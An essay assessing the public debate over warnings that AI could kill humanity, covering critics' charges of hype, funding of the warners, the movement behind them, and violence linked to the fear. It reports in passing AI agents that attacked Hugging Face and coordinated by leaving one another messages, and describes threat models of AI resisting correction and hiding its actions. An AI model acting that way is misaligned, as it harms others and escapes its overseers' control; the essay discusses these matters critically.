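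The warnings resemble an old plot in fiction, but the resemblance is not evidence for or against them. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* traces the plot to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which workers made on an assembly line wipe out humanity. Novelists are sometimes right, as H. G. Wells was when he described atomic bombs in 1914, 31 years before Hiroshima, but they have also imagined plenty of disasters that never came.

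A more serious complaint is that the warnings are vague. Speakers usually reply that nobody can predict a superintelligence's moves, and if they do offer a detailed scenario, they risk being accused of writing science fiction. Yudkowsky and Soares put one in their book, about an AI called Sable, and Scott Alexander, who liked the book, thought that part was needlessly dramatic. Speakers would do better to say which abilities a system would need before it could escape for good, and how to test for them, so that listeners have a claim they can check.

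In an MIT Technology Review analysis summarised by Business Today, one contributor saw no realistic path from AI's current capabilities to human extinction. Another disagreed, pointing out that some developments once dismissed as speculation have become plausible. The first contributor may well be right, but this doesn't refute Coxon, who told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction.

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that a language model has no more inner goals than a thermostat. He accepts that researchers may talk as if it had goals, because that helps to predict its behaviour, but says they go wrong when they treat these fictional goals as real causes that can produce further goals, such as staying switched on. His warning about language is fair, but a system without inner goals can still do harm, just as a thermostat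 can overheat a house. Seymour also calls a model a fixed function that doesn't persist over time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got around this by leaving one another messages.

Numerical estimates can mislead because they look like measurements. They are also easy to attribute to the wrong person when they are given without the reasoning behind them. *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) gives 10% as Coxon's own estimate, though the figure seems to have been Hubinger's.

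Describing a risk in words can be worse than giving a number, though. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to write that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked the others what odds they had meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. Two speakers' p(doom) figures show how far apart their estimates are if both mean the same outcome and period, even if the figures are poor evidence of the actual risk.

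### Whether the warnings are advertising

Seymour borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". By this argument, a machine powerful enough to kill everyone also sounds worth an enormous investment. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but he thinks the danger gives conscientious people an excuse to build the technology before somebody worse does. He notes that such fears were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015. The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx is less charitable in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), and thinks the companies' predictions of disaster bring them press coverage and impress investors.

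Business Today repeats MIT Technology Review's reply that telling people your product may be catastrophic is not an obvious way to sell it. But Anthropic went public at $1.5 trillion two months after Coxon and Hubinger gave their warnings, so the warnings didn't scare investors away. That doesn't show that the warnings attracted investors, who could also see that Anthropic had products people pay for. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, somebody could compare how they move with how other technology companies' shares move on days when Anthropic staff issue a new warning.

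Cal Newport calls AI companies' warnings about their own products "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing a slick report that its F-150 trucks might burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing while "less cautious" carmakers exist. In a New York Times essay quoted in Observational Epidemiology's *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026), he argues that either the companies believe their warnings and should stop, or they are being cynical.

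The dilemma leaves out the companies' usual reason for carrying on, that a less careful rival would take their place. This belief is convenient for them, but they may still hold it sincerely. The comparison with Ford also partly weakens Newport's argument. American law requires a carmaker that finds a safety defect to tell the regulator and recall the vehicles, so Ford couldn't publish such a report and carry on selling. The United States has no equivalent recall law for AI models. Companies that sincerely fear less careful rivals should want one that binds everybody, and how hard they lobby for it is a better test of their sincerity than what they say about extinction.

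Actions that lose a company money are also better evidence of its beliefs than statements are. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, notes that OpenAI decided not to release its latest model because of safety concerns. A company that only wanted to look powerful could have given the warning and still sold the model. But a company might hold back a model to avoid lawsuits or angry customers, so the decision doesn't prove that OpenAI's leaders fear extinction.

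The marketing theory is least convincing for people who don't sell AI. Hinton has left Google, Yampolskiy works for a university, and MIRI wants governments to shut down the companies' main business. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* responds that some people are selling the panic itself, and names Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that both companies and commentators gain from frightening stories, which draw bigger audiences. The argument has some merit, since MIRI depends on donors who fear AI and would find it hard to announce that the danger had passed.

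The critics also have financial interests. Longreads (2025), recommending a profile of Zitron, notes that he still works as a publicist for mostly technology clients, including some in AI. Marx has a podcast and a newsletter with paying subscribers. Almost everyone in this debate earns a living from their opinions, so that alone should not disqualify anyone from giving them.

### The movement behind the warnings

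About a decade ago, O'Connell spent months listening to people who feared AI. Their figurehead was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. O'Connell wasn't persuaded, and he came to think their kind of rationalism could, at its extreme, amount to madness. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* adds that Coxon spent his formative years in London's rationalist scene. Its writer considers the popular versions of rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future deserves great moral weight) a mix of absurd ideas, and he is troubled that so many people who warn about AI hold them.

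Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on language models, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, argue that many of the people racing to build general AI and many of those who fear it belong to the same ideological tradition. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) groups seven overlapping ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, and traces them to twentieth-century eugenics. The science writer Adam Becker argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that the future people in this tradition imagine, with superintelligence and vast settlements in space, has little support in science.

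A small group of insiders can also shape the news. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Prospect, complains that journalists listen wide-eyed to people in the industry, whether boosters or doomers, and either ignore critics or put them in the "sceptics box". She wants journalists to consult many other kinds of expert. This is good advice, because people who build AI have no special knowledge of, for example, how governments respond to a disaster.

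However, the fear is older than the movement. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Hinton and Bengio came to their views after long careers in neural networks. They had heard the movement's arguments by then, so they didn't reach those views fully independently, but few people were better placed to reject the arguments.

Surveys show that some worry about catastrophe is common among AI researchers outside the movement, but few are nearly certain of it. The median AI researcher put the risk of extinction or a similar disaster at 5% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024, while MIRI puts it above 90% unless governments act. The questions differed, but not by enough to explain a gap that size.

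Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* finds people from the same circles both developing AI and warning about it. If people with the same background can either build superintelligence or demand a ban on it, that background doesn't settle the question for them, let alone for everyone else. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* discusses at length a think tank that estimated the moral weight of a shrimp compared with a person. That estimate has no bearing on whether OpenAI can keep its agents inside a test, though readers may find it ridiculous. Talking Points Memo's writer, who thinks little of these philosophies, also warns that their absurdity doesn't show that AI is fine.

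### More certainty than the argument supports

Hostile reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disliked its tone as much as its argument. In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual. Becker, in The Atlantic, granted that Yudkowsky and Soares were sincere but thought they had failed to make a scientific case. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) writes that the book and *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, both claim superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within the next decade. But the book's thesis is conditional, as the "if" in its title indicates, and has no deadline. Since an academic assessing the book misread it this way, casual readers probably do too.

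Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that no evidence could count against the warnings. They have an obvious stake, since they run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work across the economy, and they open by saying that their critics accuse them of destroying the world. But they have found a real weakness. Soares says that good behaviour by today's models settles nothing. If he is right, the decisive test will come too late for anyone to use the result. He could partly answer them by predicting which kinds of bad behaviour developers will fail to train out of the next few models.

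Reviewers who share the concern also thought the book stated its case with too much confidence. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, had hoped for an argument that accounted for recent progress in AI and earlier criticism, but didn't think the book offered one. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk, thought the case depended on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, for which the book gave little argument. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the case doesn't depend on such a leap. These reviews matter more than Marche's because neither reviewer wanted to dismiss the subject.

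The conclusion requires confidence in four successive steps. On the speakers' account, a superintelligence built with today's methods would have goals nobody intended, it would resist correction, people would get no second try, and they would die. If p is the typical probability of each step, given the steps before it, the probability of all four is p⁴.

- To be 90% sure of the outcome, p must be 0.9^(1/4), or about 97%.
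- To think it more likely than not, p must be above 0.5^(1/4), or about 84%.

The requirement falls a little if people could also die in some way that skips a step. Even so, a probability of 97% at each of four steps is hard to justify with an argument that relies so heavily on comparisons with evolution and chess. The lower figure is much easier to defend and would still justify alarm. Soares (2026) words the claim better in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, saying only that everyone's death is "the most likely outcome".

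Speakers also take a risk when they give dates. Andrew Doyle recalls that the ecologist Guy McPherson predicted humans would be extinct by 2026, and thinks failed climate prophecies have made people too ready to dismiss AI researchers. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, most people will remember Coxon's line about the end of the decade but forget that he was reporting a fear that AI "could" kill everyone.

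Others object to the proposed halt. A reader of Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten called it "a completely obvious non-starter", because it asks rival powers to give up something before any of them has built it. Another would never trust a foreign government not to work on such a technology in secret. They may be right that a halt is politically impossible, but if the danger is real, that would leave people in more trouble than MIRI thinks.

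### Who pays the messengers

Critics on both the left and the right have looked at who funds the people giving the warnings. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* describes a movement that built substantial financial, media and lobbying power with help from rich patrons, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype founder Jaan Tallinn. According to DataRepublican, right-wing posters on X asked after Coxon resigned whether the outcry was a campaign, and traced money to METR and other nonprofits.

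One objection is that funding may bias what the public hears about AI risk. Several of the YouTube channels that explain the subject rely on grants. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose funders have included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms and publishes Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy. The centre says its funders don't control what its journalists write. Even so, reporters may guess what a donor would like without being told, and an organisation that chooses its fellows can favour people who already worry about AI.

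Shared funding isn't evidence of a coordinated campaign, and it doesn't make a claim false. For example, OpenAI had good reason to dispute METR's damaging account of the Hugging Face attack, but its own report described the same main events. Anyone who suspects funded journalists of bias could check whether those journalists quote sceptics less often, or need more corrections, than colleagues in the same newsrooms.

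The AI industry pays for messages too. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That is over 20 times what Rational Animations, the most expensive channel on Abramovitch's list, had spent. Industry money also funds the other side. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The philanthropists Moskovitz and Tallinn have industry ties as well. Both were early investors in Anthropic, which may matter to readers of grant-funded reporting on the company.

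A fair rule would require every creator or journalist to name the funder in the video or article, say whether the funder saw the script, and mention any stake the funder has in an AI company. American rules on sponsored posts mainly cover products for sale, so someone paid to promote a cause may have no clear duty to disclose the payment.

### Despair and violence

Forlini writes that posts like Coxon's leave the public unsettled and anxious. That is plausible, but it is a reporter's impression, and a clinical claim needs better evidence. Researchers could survey young people about AI, as Caroline Hickman and colleagues did about climate change in 2021. They surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and more than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. A high figure for AI would be a reason for speakers to avoid exaggeration and suggest something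 useful to do, but not to keep quiet about a danger they believe in, just as a doctor shouldn't hide a diagnosis because it is upsetting.

A more serious objection is that the warnings lead to violence. Prosecutors say that in April 2026 a 20-year-old from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. According to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), the man was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder.

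The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* blames the speakers' ideas for the attack. Its writer accepts that PauseAI and similar groups sincerely condemned it, but asks what moral rule tells people who expect extinction to stop at petitions once petitions have failed. Even someone who judges acts only by their results can reject such violence, because many companies in several countries are building advanced AI. Killing one executive wouldn't stop them, and it would discredit everyone who is asking governments to act. Yudkowsky proposed air strikes, but by governments, not individuals. Most people also think murder is wrong whatever it might achieve, and they can keep that view while believing that AI is dangerous.

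The public record doesn't establish what drove the accused man. PauseAI said he had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages, none of them an explicit call to violence, though moderators had flagged one as ambiguous. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reported that it was unclear which events or content had prompted him. In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). An FBI official had called the attack planned and targeted. Both accounts could be true, because people with psychosis can make plans. If his lawyer is right, talk of extinction may have shaped what he feared without causing his illness.

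The belief that AI will destroy humanity very rarely leads to an attack by itself. In Politico's poll, 17% of American adults, or about 45 million people, thought this outcome was almost certain. But a single attacker can kill somebody. After the attack, Altman wrote that fear about AI "is justified" and asked people to tone down their rhetoric. Speakers can do that without weakening their argument much, by condemning violence before an attack as well as after one.

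### Soares and Marx in Zeteo

In September 2026 the news site Zeteo published essays by Soares and Marx on consecutive days, as the two sides of the dispute. The two men mostly address different questions, and their claims could both be true. Soares argues that building smarter-than-human AI with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, while Marx argues that people in the industry aren't reliable sources on where it is heading.

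Soares leaves himself open to Marx's criticism by citing the alarm of AI company employees, the people Marx trusts least. He also calls the view that there is at least a 10% chance of extinction a "slightly weaker version" of his own, but it is much weaker, because someone who puts the chance at 10% thinks survival is nine times as likely as extinction. He has better support for his claim that this view has become mainstream among AI researchers, which the December 2024 survey also suggests.

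Marx can be just as overconfident. In *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, published nine days later, Marx (2026) writes that the industry's scenarios "will never come into being", without offering the proof he would expect from Yudkowsky. He also says the fear is that chatbots will become sentient, which isn't what Soares argues.

Marx's main example is the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, where a shooter killed eight people, most of them at a school. Drawing on other outlets' reporting, Marx writes that the shooter's violent conversations with ChatGPT had worried OpenAI staff. The company banned the account but decided not to alert the authorities, and the shooter used a second account to plan the attack. Victims, their families and the province of British Columbia are suing OpenAI. Marx tells the story to show that talk of extinction hides harms that have already happened,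 but it equally supports Soares's distrust of the companies, because staff saw a danger and their leaders decided on their own what to do about it.

Soares and Marx both think the companies are behaving badly. Soares asks why they don't stop if they are so worried, and Marx considers the companies themselves the greater threat. Among other sceptics, Zitron called the companies reckless in Bartlett's debate, and Geiger compares their culture with the ones behind Chernobyl, the Challenger disaster and the Boeing 737 Max crashes. Geiger likens the Hugging Face attack to letting a rabid dog off its leash in a dog park and then denying responsibility. He also wants every AI system to have a kill switch, similar to the off-switch MIRI requests. Gebru and Torres want engineers to build systems with a defined purpose that somebody can test, much as Soares and Yampolskiy prefer specialised AI to general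 AI.

Soares and Marx could therefore both support inspectors with the power to read an AI company's incident records and stop a training run. Marx would probably want the inspectors to look for conversations like the shooter's, while Soares would probably want them to look for AI agents that hide what they are doing.
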